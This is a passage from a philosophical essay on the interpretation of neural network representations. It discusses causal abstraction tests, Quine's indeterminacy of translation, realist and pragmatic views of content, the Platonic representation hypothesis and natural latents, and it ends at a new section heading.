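With no limit on alignment maps, the test for causal abstraction becomes almost impossible to fail. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction, under interchange interventions, of any network that meets five assumptions:

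1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network's neurons can be divided into groups that follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under the second assumption, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can determine which input the network received, calculate the value the algorithm's variable would have, and put it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map has to turn the coordinates back into activations that produce the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption ensures that such activations exist. Researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map performs.

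The small exclusive-or network does not meet the second assumption, because 01 and 10 produce the same h₁ and h₂, so no map, however complicated, could find a variable for "the first bit is on" in those two values. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly meet this assumption before training, if we ignore rounding.

In one experiment, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to answer "Juana". The candidate algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a neural network as the alignment map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

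When Sutter and colleagues tested these maps on names they had not been trained on, accuracy fell to a low level, so the maps had probably memorised facts about particular names. Linear maps also failed on the random models, and as a model was trained, their accuracy rose roughly in step with its performance. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that the learned map would work on new inputs.

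### Quine's rabbits

Quine had argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that ordinary languages also have rival interpretations. He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits too, since a rabbit is present exactly when its parts are. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the speaker's word for "the same". If that word means "part of the same rabbit as", the answers will still fit "undetached rabbit part".

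Quine concluded that two conflicting translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact would make one of them right. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, points out that this example supports only the inscrutability of reference, the claim that no fact settles what a language's terms refer to. If reference is inscrutable, Quine's test for ontological commitment gives an answer only relative to a translation. The indeterminacy of translation is a separate claim about what whole sentences mean. Quine based it on the idea that even all possible observations do not determine which scientific theory is true. If two theories of physics fit every observation, a translator who has matched all of a foreign physicist's observation reports could still translate the physicist's other sentences as either theory.

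Gareth Evans and Crispin Wright objected that strange translations need complicated adjustments elsewhere, and that simplicity can be a sign of truth in a theory of meaning. In reply, Calvo Garzon constructs a strange scheme of reference that he argues is as simple as the ordinary one. Wright had also proposed judging theories by their psychological simplicity. Calvo Garzon thinks this test might count against the strange scheme if people think in an inner language. But he argues that it favours neither scheme if the mind works like Jeff Elman's recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time as a path through activation space.

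Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell developed a way to compare two neural networks by the distances between their internal states, and the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that this method could support a robust theory of translation. Calvo Garzon replies that the method still allows more than one translation between the same networks. This might be so because the distances between a network's states stay the same whether we label one of them "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part".

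### Facts that could still decide

We know every weight in the small network and can calculate the result of any intervention. This is the equivalent of examining a speaker's brain, which one might hope would settle what "gavagai" refers to. The only evidence left to consult is the network's history and its relations to the world.

A network's relations to the world can rule out many interpretations. Suppose engineers build the network into two alarms, one connected to a pair of doors and the other to a pair of windows. The weights are identical, but h₁ tracks open doors in one alarm and open windows in the other. Someone who saw only the weights could not tell which, but could find out by following the wires, so this is underdetermination.

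On Shea's account, content depends partly on what made a state successful, so the training history might also help settle whether h₁ means "how many" or "at least one". Suppose training had penalised the squared distance between the output and the correct value, 0 or 1. On input 11, h₁ is 2 and the output is exactly 0. If h₁ had marked only "at least one", it would have been 1, giving an output of 1 − 2 = −1 and a penalty of 1. Training would therefore have favoured the count. But if training had penalised only wrong answers of "true" or "false", −1 would have been as good as 0, and the history would give no reason to prefer either reading. On Shea's account, there would then seem to be no other fact that could settle what h₁ means, so its meaning would be indeterminate even though the network has only two hidden numbers.

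The case of the two algorithms is slightly different because both descriptions are true. The value of h₁ is the count, and h₁ − h₂ marks whether at least one bit is on. The descriptions conflict only if someone adds that the network really uses one pair of variables rather than the other. Mace raised the same problem about vehicles, and knowing all the weights does not solve it. The Clock and the Pizza, by contrast, give different scores to the same pairs of numbers, so researchers can distinguish them by experiment.

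Méloux and colleagues show that the usual criteria don't select a single interpretation. This is underdetermination only relative to those criteria, because the search for labels left out some possible interventions and neither search considered history. Some of the rival interpretations may turn out to be indeterminate, but we can't tell which from the counts. The theorem about alignment maps shows that a test can fail to distinguish between interpretations. It doesn't show that networks lack a definite one, just as a set of scales that reads 5 kg for every object doesn't show that objects lack a definite weight.

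Quine's rabbit example is a better candidate for indeterminacy. W could stand for H2O or for undetached portions of H2O, which are always present together. Training could not have favoured one of them, and anyone who names a sample of water also points at a portion of it. But a laboratory would rarely need to choose between these labels. H2O, clear drinkable liquids and the word "water" can each be present without the others, so experiments can still count against one of those labels even if Quine is right about rabbits. Joshi and colleagues cite Quine when they note that "cold" might be about temperature, discomfort or a metaphor, but in some situations one of these meanings applies without the others.

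### Limiting the alignment maps

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones or rotations. In the small network, if only rotations are allowed, the counting algorithm is the only one of the two that is exact. The directions for h₁ − h₂ and h₂ are not at right angles, so no rotation produces that pair. A rotation that keeps h₁ − h₂ has to pair it with h₁ + h₂ (apart from scaling). If we then take the value of h₁ − h₂ from input 00 and put it into the run on 01, the output is −0.5, whereas "at least one" minus "both" predicts 0.

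But the weights alone give us no reason to prefer rotations. Geiger and colleagues think the choice of maps should depend on what we want from a computational explanation. Sutter, Minder and their co-authors recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly. But limiting the maps means assuming something about how networks store information, so the results can't independently confirm that assumption, and it is sometimes false. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained by Csordás and others to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a vector stores which symbol appeared and its length stores the symbol's position. A search limited to linear maps could miss this.

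Linear maps can also find features that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched the language model pythia-1b for a feature that no competent English speaker would have: making a verb plural when the subject is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They found a linear map under which swaps had this effect. The map combined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects with one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Moving along the combined direction turned a difference in gender into a difference in number, although the model does not normally connect the two.

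This resembles the earlier example with c and d, except that the direction that changes the output need not be normally dormant. Nobody would believe that the model has a rule linking women to plural verbs, so this feature is harmless, but others are more plausible. In 27 + 64, the units add to more than 9, so a person carries a one. A published benchmark suggests that models might have a variable for this carry. In Llama 3.1 8B, the team used the same kind of map to find a feature that changed the tens digit as expected. But when they deleted the two dimensions containing it, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They consider this strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on the feature, though other parts of the model might have compensated.

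These maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. Rotations alone worked less well in both tasks, but the team proves that they can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions. Restricting the maps further therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about maps made complex enough to pass a test. Assigning separate parts of the system to each variable and intervening on several variables at once both help, but the paper leaves open which of the valid abstractions are also good explanations.

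### Natural contents and good explanations

Lewis defended his preference for natural categories in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where he argued that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. He applied this idea to a puzzle from Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Lewis held that the person means addition because it is the more natural of the two. On his view, naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation correct, as well as evidence that it is correct.

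This would favour H2O over undetached portions of H2O as the content of W, if H2O is the more natural kind. But we would have to accept a ranking of properties that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and know enough of it to use it. It is hard to say, for example, whether "how many" is more natural than "at least one". The ranking might also mislead us, because H2O is presumably more natural than "clear drinkable liquid", but W might still respond to drinks. Lewis balanced naturalness against fit with behaviour, so enough activations on gin could outweigh the naturalness of H2O, but there is no agreed way to decide how many are enough. A network trained on text might also sort things in ways that match no natural kind.

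A less metaphysical approach is to choose the interpretation with the best explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, generality and predictive success. Geiger and colleagues argue that we may need some preference of this kind to say that a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network judges correctly whether objects match, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and by that standard the network has made no error. An algorithm without the exception fits slightly less well, but it allows us to say that the network misrepresented the pair. This is another form of the disjunction problem. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may generally be better for prediction. They add that the case for the simpler algorithm would be stronger if the larger system treated the exceptional answer as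 an error and tended to correct it.

To choose between interpretations by their simplicity, we must assume that simpler ones are more likely to be true, not just more convenient. Calvo Garzon denied this in arguing against Evans and Wright. Even if they are more likely to be true, simplicity may not select a single interpretation. Méloux and colleagues report that it did not in their networks, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one.

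Success on new cases is a safer guide, because an interpretation can clearly fail on them, as the maps trained on one set of names did. But it is not sufficient, because the feature that linked women to plural verbs also worked on sentences the researchers had held out for testing.

### When two interpretations count as one

Perhaps we shouldn't treat two interpretations as rivals if every model that implements one also implements the other. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent when they have the same implementations in this sense.

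They use this to test whether two models share an interpretation without identifying it. For each model, they make variants by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and they assume these variants keep the original's interpretation. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. The two models score 1, meaning they are indistinguishable, if a model is closer to its own variant only half the time, and 0 if it is always closer to its own variant.

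Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose programs they already knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, turned them into networks, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sorted the list and two relied on counting. Networks with the same program got high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects broad similarities between methods.

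They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of working out who received the mango. Equivalence scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one that scores as equivalent.

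This approach makes some questions about content disappear and leaves others unanswered. A high score does not show what the shared interpretation is. Whether two algorithms count as the same interpretation can also depend on which maps we allow. For two bits, the number that are on equals "at least one" plus "both", with each counted as 0 or 1. If a network stores "at least one" and "both" as numbers, we can therefore use a linear map to describe it as storing the count and "both". If we allow linear maps, the two algorithms seem to have the same implementations and would count as one interpretation, but they count as two if each variable must have its own neuron.

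Equivalence of this kind also depends on how a network computes, not on what its states refer to. The door alarm and the window alarm have the same weights, so they would count as equivalent even though h₁ tracks doors in one and windows in the other. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" would presumably have the same implementations too. Treating them as one interpretation avoids choosing between them, but it means accepting Quine's point that nothing about the speaker makes one correct rather than the other.

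## Realist and pragmatic views of network representations

Whether two descriptions of a network are rivals depends partly on what a description of content is for. Suppose a laboratory calls W "the H2O direction", then tests it on passages about gin and renames it "the direction for clear drinkable liquids". A realist would say that W had a content all along and the laboratory had misidentified it, while a pragmatist would say that the old label was a tool for explaining the model's behaviour and the laboratory has found a better one.

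Realists and pragmatists agree about most of this case, since a pragmatist can also call a label mistaken if it leads people to expect the wrong activations. They disagree when changing the label does not change the expected results. For example, one team might study how the model answers chemistry questions while another studies how it writes restaurant reviews. The teams could agree on every measurement of W but find different labels helpful. A pragmatist can accept both labels, while a realist has to say that at least one team is wrong or that there is no fact about which label is correct.

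### Representations or a look-up table

The most basic realist claim is that language models have representations at all. Yetman defends this claim against the idea that a model looks up its answers. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 contains the answer to 7 × 8 but not to 13 × 12, whereas someone who represents numbers and knows how to combine them can work out both. If language models were lookup tables filled in from their training text, there would be little reason to think that their internal states represented anything.

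An experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) is part of the evidence against this. They gave a language model sixty examples that paired colour names with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. The model might have memorised such pairs from its training text, so they also rotated the whole set of colours, which gave every code a new name but kept the colours' relative positions. The model did just as well (36%). It is unlikely to have seen these pairs before, so it seems to have used the relations between the colours.

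A defender of tables could reply that the matching is only approximate. For example, a translation program with entries for "cat" and "kitten" might handle the new word "kitty" by finding that it shares more pairs of letters with "kitten". Yetman answers that such a program is already comparing the input with stored representations of earlier inputs. This answer makes the realist claim easier to defend but also weaker, because pairs of letters are features of text. Yetman's argument does not settle whether language models represent text or the world, or what determines the content of their states. A network could therefore have representations in this sense even if every published label for them were wrong.

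Good behaviour alone does not show that a system has representations. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken before. She may have a map, or she may have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. To tell which, we have to look at how she finds her way. Yetman requires, among other things, that a representation support behaviour that still works when circumstances change a little. Maha's habit would not meet this condition if a closed road kept her from reaching the school. But Yetman accepts that no general rule sets how much change the behaviour must withstand, because that depends on the task and on what we want to explain. So even on this realist account, which states count as representations depends partly on what we want to explain.

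### Explanations inside the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the stronger claim that a network that works well on new inputs contains an explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call this the ur-explanation and argue that it is unique. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at every layer match the network's own, so matching the outputs is not enough. On this view, someone who said that a Pizza network used the Clock method would be wrong, whatever the explanation was for.

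Faithfulness in this sense tests the calculation but doesn't settle the content. Two laboratories could agree on all of W's activations, disagree about whether W stands for H2O or the word "water", and still give equally faithful explanations. The claim of uniqueness has the same problem, since the small exclusive-or network had two exact descriptions, one in terms of a count and one in terms of "at least one", that imply the same activations.

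Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect activations with the world by borrowing the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true and describe real things. Putnam argued that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. If there were no electrons, for example, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that theories about them predict so much so accurately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument first to infer from a network's success on new cases that its states probably correspond to things in the world. They then use it to infer that a researcher's explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it predicts the activations at each layer and interventions confirm that these activations are representations.

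The network that Vafa and colleagues studied predicted planetary orbits accurately but showed no sign of having learned Newton's law. This is a problem for the argument that a network's success shows that its representations correspond to the world. Rules of thumb that fit the training data can also work on similar new data, so the network's success was not a miracle. The argument is more convincing for a network that succeeds in circumstances very different from its training.

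How strongly a passed test supports a researcher's explanation depends on how many wrong explanations could also pass. Suppose that one in fifty proposed explanations is right, and that the test passes 95% of right explanations and 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 explanations, 20 are right and 19 of these pass, while 980 are wrong and 49 of these pass. Only 19 of the 68 that pass, or 28%, are therefore right. Overlooking the low share of right explanations among those proposed is the base-rate fallacy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a version of the no-miracles argument by Dawid and Hartmann that avoids this fallacy, but it relies on how often theories in a field succeed. Interpretability has a short record, and Méloux and colleagues' search found tens of thousands of labellings for one tiny network, which suggests that the share of right explanations can be very low.

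Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends partly on who wants it. Someone who needs a guarantee that a model is safe requires a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it. Researchers also build assumptions into their methods. Those who use an SAE, for example, assume that features are sparse and combine by addition. A realist of this kind can therefore distinguish revisions that meet new needs from revisions that correct errors. If a laboratory changes W's label from "water" to "fresh water" because it now needs more detail, the old label may not have been an error, but changing "H2O" to "the word 'water'" does correct one.

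On this view, an attribution could also be wrong in a way that nobody could correct. A network might depend on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people could not understand even with a good explanation. No human label would fit such a concept, so any revised label would also be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in such systems, but they leave arguing for this to future work.

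### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, is a realist about what a system computes but a pragmatist about what its states represent. Her main example, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), is David Marr's theory of vision. In Marr's theory, an early stage of the visual system computes

∇²G ∗ I

where I is the pattern of light on the retina, G is a bell-shaped blur, and ∗ applies the blur across the whole pattern. ∇² is an operation whose result crosses zero where the brightness changes abruptly, which often happens at the edge of an object.

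On Egan's view, the theory proper specifies this mathematical function. The same mechanism would compute the same function if it were part of an ear, where it would have nothing to do with the edges of objects. When scientists call its output a representation of edges, they add a gloss that connects the calculation to the ability they want to explain, seeing in ordinary surroundings. A gloss can be more or less helpful, but the mechanism has no privileged content that the gloss must match.

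Neural networks fit this picture well, because researchers know exactly which function each layer computes. They could describe how earlier activations determine W and how W changes the scores of later words, without mentioning water. "H2O" might then be a good label for the team studying chemistry questions, and "clear drinkable liquid" for the team studying restaurant reviews. People would usually change the label because they wanted to explain something different.

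On Egan's view, experiments can still correct researchers. The Clock and the Pizza compute different scores for the same pair of numbers, so anyone who confuses them is wrong about the function being computed. The dispute over matrices and cosets was also about mathematics. Much of the best evidence that attributions can be revised therefore comes from cases where a realist and Egan would agree. They would disagree about W, because its label concerns something outside the network.

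Shea's account gives content a larger role, tying it to a system's task and the relation that explains its success. Yetman repeats Shea's example of a squirrel that reliably reaches a bird feeder. A description of its nerves and muscles would differ for every route, but the hypothesis that it represents the feeder's location explains its success on all of them. We can extend the example by supposing that someone moves the feeder overnight. In the morning the squirrel makes the same internal calculation as before and jumps to the wrong place. The calculation alone can't explain why the squirrel succeeded yesterday and failed today, but the change from a correct representation to an incorrect one can.

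Egan could reply that the calculation and the position of the feeder together explain both results, and that "the squirrel misrepresents the feeder's position" is just a convenient summary. Whether this reply works depends on whether the summary identifies a pattern that the longer explanation misses. If W is active on passages about rain, ice and steam, labelling it "H2O" lets us predict that it will also be active on a passage about hail. With only the weights, we would have to run the model to predict this. A pragmatist can count the label as a convenience for people. A realist will say that the passages have something in common whether or not anyone finds the label convenient, and that the model's success depends on what they have in common.

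The philosopher Andrew Richmond takes a position between these. He is a realist about explanations that appeal to representations, but he does not think these explanations need a theory of what representation is. Similarly, Victor Regnault did not need a theory of heat to find out which thermometers were more consistent. Richmond's position is attractive for a laboratory because researchers could treat a revised label as an ordinary correction to an explanation and test it like any other. It is less helpful when theories of content disagree. Researchers might know everything about how a model processes W on gin and still need to decide whether the activation is an error.

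### Whole models and their parts

Other doubts concern which part of a network has the content. Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that deep networks do represent things in the world, but that researchers are generally not justified in assigning a meaning to each part. He distinguishes two senses of "representation". In neuroscience and AI, an activation pattern counts as a representation because of what it does inside the system. Philosophers of science use the word for a relation between a model and its target, such as the similarity between a scale model of a bridge and the bridge.

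Such models differ in how many of their parts have a meaning. In a simple regression equation, nearly every variable stands for a measured quantity. At the other extreme, physicists have simulated liquids with points that move between the corners of a grid in discrete time steps. The overall flow can resemble a real liquid's, but real liquids have no grid, and anyone who took the points for molecules would draw false conclusions. Duede thinks deep networks are closer to the grid simulation. People assign the inputs and outputs meanings such as "height in centimetres", but we have no general reason to think that the units, layers and weights between them stand for particular aspects of the target.

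One of Duede's cases is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a chemical compound. The scientists who built it found that its first layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, while later layers seemed to respond to interactions between elements. They concluded that it had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed, without showing it, that the layers have contents which later layers combine. He says we know only that each layer transforms the output of the previous one. He compares this to a photograph of a painting of an orchard, which preserves information about the orchard but represents the painting.

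The comparison is less decisive than it seems, because what a picture represents may depend on how people use it. Someone who follows the photograph to find their way around the orchard seems to be using it to represent the orchard. For a network, we would need to know what the later layers do with the information, and we can't learn that by visually inspecting the activations.

Duede also considers the possibility that every unit helps to represent everything. If so, changing one weight would alter the whole representation, and there would be no reason to expect any individual unit to have its own content. This is a good argument against labelling single units, but a direction can have a clear role even if it involves every unit in a layer. The interventions on single directions in Othello-GPT are evidence that parts of one small network have their own content. Duede's claim is about what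 we may assume in general, so these results do not refute it, but they show what sort of experiment could justify an exception.

Duede distinguishes interpretations of how a model reaches its outputs from interpretations of what its parts stand for in the world. On his view, a laboratory that changed W's label from "H2O" to "clear drinkable liquid" might have replaced one unjustified claim about the world with another. If its experiments showed only that W makes certain words more likely, the laboratory should say that and withdraw the claim about water.

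Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, is more willing to say that networks learn concepts. His conditions for a part of a model to represent a learned concept resemble Harding's conditions of information and use. The part must be active on instances of the concept and play the concept's role in the model's predictions. The variable m in Newton's law of gravitation represents mass in this way, since increasing an object's mass increases the predicted pull.

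He concludes that networks probably learn both human concepts and concepts that people do not use. The evidence that they learn human concepts includes transfer learning, in which a network uses what it learned on one task to do another. The evidence against this includes adversarial examples, which are images that a network confidently misclassifies after changes too small for people to see. Research by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that networks also rely on patterns of texture that help with prediction but that people ignore. The label "leopard" might therefore be only the nearest human word for what a network uses to recognise leopards.

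According to Freiesleben, the evidence that single units represent human concepts is very weak. The units often respond only weakly to the concepts they supposedly represent, and they do not play the concepts' functional role. Suppose a laboratory identifies a "wheel" unit, then deletes it and finds that the network handles wheels just as well. The laboratory was wrong to think that this unit carried the concept, but the network may still have a concept of wheels spread across many units.

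This makes it hard for pragmatists to use his work as support. He treats it as an empirical question which concepts a network has, and where, and he criticises other researchers for not making their claims testable. Someone can therefore reject nearly all existing labels for individual units and still be a realist about content. Duede's caution about a network's parts is also compatible with realism, since he is warning against a mistake about what the network represents.

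### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Realists could answer some of these doubts by pointing to agreement between networks. If networks with different designs and training data organised their activations in the same way, this would suggest that researchers had not simply read that organisation into them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On their view, a photograph of a river and a sentence about it both reflect the same world, so a good image network and a good language model should represent that world similarly.

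We can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and the positions in them have no shared meaning. Researchers instead compare how similar each network treats the same inputs as being. For a network f, the similarity of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ might be

K_f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of activations entry by entry and adding up the results. The table of similarities for all pairs of inputs is called a kernel, and two networks are aligned to the extent that their kernels match. In this invented example, the image network sees photographs and the language model reads their captions.

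| Pair | Similarity in the image network | Similarity in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| River and lake | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| River and desk | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lake and desk | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The values differ, but both networks put the river close to the lake and far from the desk. Huh and colleagues' main measure uses only information about which inputs are close to each other. For each input, it lists the most similar other inputs in each network and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. If each list has ten inputs and they share two, the score for that input is 0.2.

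Huh and colleagues found that alignment increased as networks became larger and did better on standard benchmarks. This held across networks with different designs, and even between image and text networks, although the image-text scores rose only to about 0.16 out of a possible 1. The researchers left open whether this was strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with important differences still to explain.

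Some of the increase may have had nothing to do with reality. As Landau and Keren recount in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger networks provide more opportunities for accidental correlations. Suppose we have five photographs of water and five of other things, and a network whose units each turn on or off at random, with equal probability, for each photograph. The chance that a given unit is on for exactly the five water photographs is 1 in 1,024. With 100 units, the chance that at least one does this is about 9%. With 10,000 units, it is over 99.9%, although the network contains no information about water.

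When Gröger and colleagues corrected for network size, many of the reported alignment effects disappeared. They described the more modest alignment that remained as "Aristotelian" rather than "Platonic". On their interpretation, networks may share local structures that matter for their tasks, but this does not show that they are converging on a single picture of reality. The correction weakens the argument from convergence but doesn't refute it, because chance doesn't explain the remaining alignment.

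### What alignment leaves open

Even perfect alignment would not show what the aligned states represent. Landau and Keren argue that measures of this kind can't solve the disjunction problem, the difficulty of distinguishing what a state represents from everything else that activates it. In the table, both networks treat the river and the lake as similar. They might do this because both places contain water, because both are outdoors, or because people photograph and describe them in similar ways. A kernel records the similarity but not the reason for it or whether it is a mistake. If two networks both put gin next to water, the kernels will match whether this is an error or a correct grouping of drinks.

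Landau and Keren suggest a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. That could be true even if we knew nothing about the nature of the underlying reality. To support a stronger claim about representation, they recommend studying what the activations do in particular tasks and how later parts of the network use them. For W, this would mean returning to the interventions that separate water from drinks, which we would still need even if we found alignment.

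Some of the agreement also has a simpler explanation, because people produced the data for both kinds of network. They photograph cars as whole objects, usually from the outside, and write about them as whole objects too. Two networks trained on these sources could both learn a category for cars because people already use one. Networks also tend to learn simple functions, which makes similar solutions more likely when the data are similar.

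Combining data of every kind, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, would be a better test of whether networks still converge. But people would still have designed the instruments and chosen what to record, so agreement could reflect those choices. It would be more informative to train separate networks on data that have little in common with everyday human life, such as simulations of galaxies or of quantum systems, and compare how they represent anything that appears in both datasets.

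The influence of human data is a problem for the claim that networks have discovered categories that exist in nature, but less so for realism about content. People's category of water is about water. If a network acquired a similar category from human writing, its states might also be about water, through the indirect links that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. Agreement between networks would then be evidence that a human label fits them, but not that every intelligent system would need that label.

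### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, have tried to say when different systems must end up with concepts that translate into one another. They use the term "latent" for a variable that a system doesn't observe directly but uses to make sense of what it does observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the observations, and let Λ be a latent. In the exact version of their definition, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

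1. Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither part of the observations tells us anything more about the other.
2. Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0. Either part by itself is enough to determine Λ.

For example, suppose someone tosses a bent coin 10,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 5,000 tosses, X₂ the rest, and Λ the coin's probability of landing heads. Once we know Λ, we can learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. We can also estimate Λ closely from either half. Λ therefore meets both conditions approximately, and a version of the theory covers such cases.

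Suppose two systems make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but one uses the natural latent Λ and the other uses the natural latent Λ′. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ′. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ. Two independent variables can each determine Λ′ only if Λ′ has just one possible value, so Λ must already determine Λ′. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so each latent determines the other, and we can translate between them. Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as stable across ontologies, where an ontology is the set of variables a system uses to model the world.

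This theorem supports shared concepts better than alignment scores do, because its conclusion follows from stated conditions. It would help with W only if those conditions held. The two systems must make the same predictions about the same observations, but a language model reads words, while people also see and drink water. A natural latent must also exist, and many useful concepts may fail one of the conditions. The theorem is about variables in a system's model of the world, so experimenters would still have to find out whether any internal state of the network represents such a variable.

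Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a container. Shortly after we observe it, the chaotic motion of the molecules makes most details useless for prediction, and energy, volume and the number of particles summarise the information that is still useful. He takes this to be a fact about the gas, not about any particular mind. Critics respond that the summary depends on how we group the molecules' detailed states, and that physics does not determine a single grouping. Entropy, for instance, depends on this choice in the usual statistical theory. Mace raised a similar worry about vehicles in the brain.

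The theorem also allows more than one description of the same latent. "H2O" and "undetached portions of H2O" determine each other, so they count as translations under the theorem, even though Quine would say they refer to different things. Guaranteeing translation is therefore weaker than guaranteeing shared reference. But the theorem could still rule out many attributions that matter in practice, such as "clear drinkable liquid", which neither determines H2O nor follows from it.

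### Laudan's objection and the realist's reply

Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories are getting closer to the truth. Convergent realists usually also claim that these theories succeed because their central terms refer to real things. Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) objects that many successful theories had central terms that referred to nothing. His examples include phlogiston and the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory, which assumed the ether, implied that a round object's shadow should have a bright spot in the middle, and experimenters found it.

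Laudan also pointed out that theories can fail for a long time even though their central terms refer. The idea that continents move, for example, had little success at first. If theories can succeed when their terms don't refer and fail when they do, we can't infer from a theory's success that its terms refer. Similarly, neither accurate predictions nor agreement between networks guarantees that a network's states correspond to anything. Nineteenth-century physicists largely agreed about the ether, partly because they had learned from the same books and experiments.

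Scientific realists have responded by defending only the parts of old theories that were responsible for their success. Kitcher distinguished the assumptions that a theory's success depends on from those it does not. John Worrall noted that Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived in the later theory of electromagnetism, and concluded that we should believe successful theories' claims about structure. A realist about networks would similarly treat the alignment that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction as evidence of shared structure. But that would not be enough to show that W means water, because alignment does not determine content.

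Critics of Kitcher's response object that it relies on hindsight, because historians may identify the working parts of a theory simply as the parts that later scientists kept. The best reply for a realist about networks is that experimenters can intervene on a direction and see whether the network's success depends on it, without waiting to learn what later scientists keep. The directions for the Othello board passed this test, but the feature that had seemed to carry the one in additions failed it. Neither result depended on what the researchers wanted to use the labels for.

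Williams's proposed experiment on capitals could also test whether a model's success depends on the real pairs of countries and capitals or on text. If it depends on the real pairs, a label about word statistics would be wrong, even if someone still found it useful.

A pragmatist can accept all these results and still hold that saying a representation is "about" something only adds an interpretation to them. The realist's reply is therefore most convincing when rival labels imply different results, as "H2O" and "clear drinkable liquid" do. If no experiment on the trained network could distinguish two labels, the realist must either find something else that could make one correct, such as the training history, or admit that the content is indeterminate between them.

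## Whether a network can revise its own concepts

Realists and pragmatists disagree about what researchers do when they relabel W, but on both views people do the revising. Whether the network that contains W can revise its own concept of water is a separate question. It obviously can in the sense that training repeatedly changes its weights. But we wouldn't say that a bathroom scale had revised its concept of weight because someone reset it to zero. When chemists revised their concept of water, they also concluded that they had been wrong about something.

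A network may also lack a single concept of water to revise. Suppose it handles water in recipes with one set of weights and water in chemistry texts with another. If it made an error about steam in a chemistry text, training would correct the second set and leave the first unchanged.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

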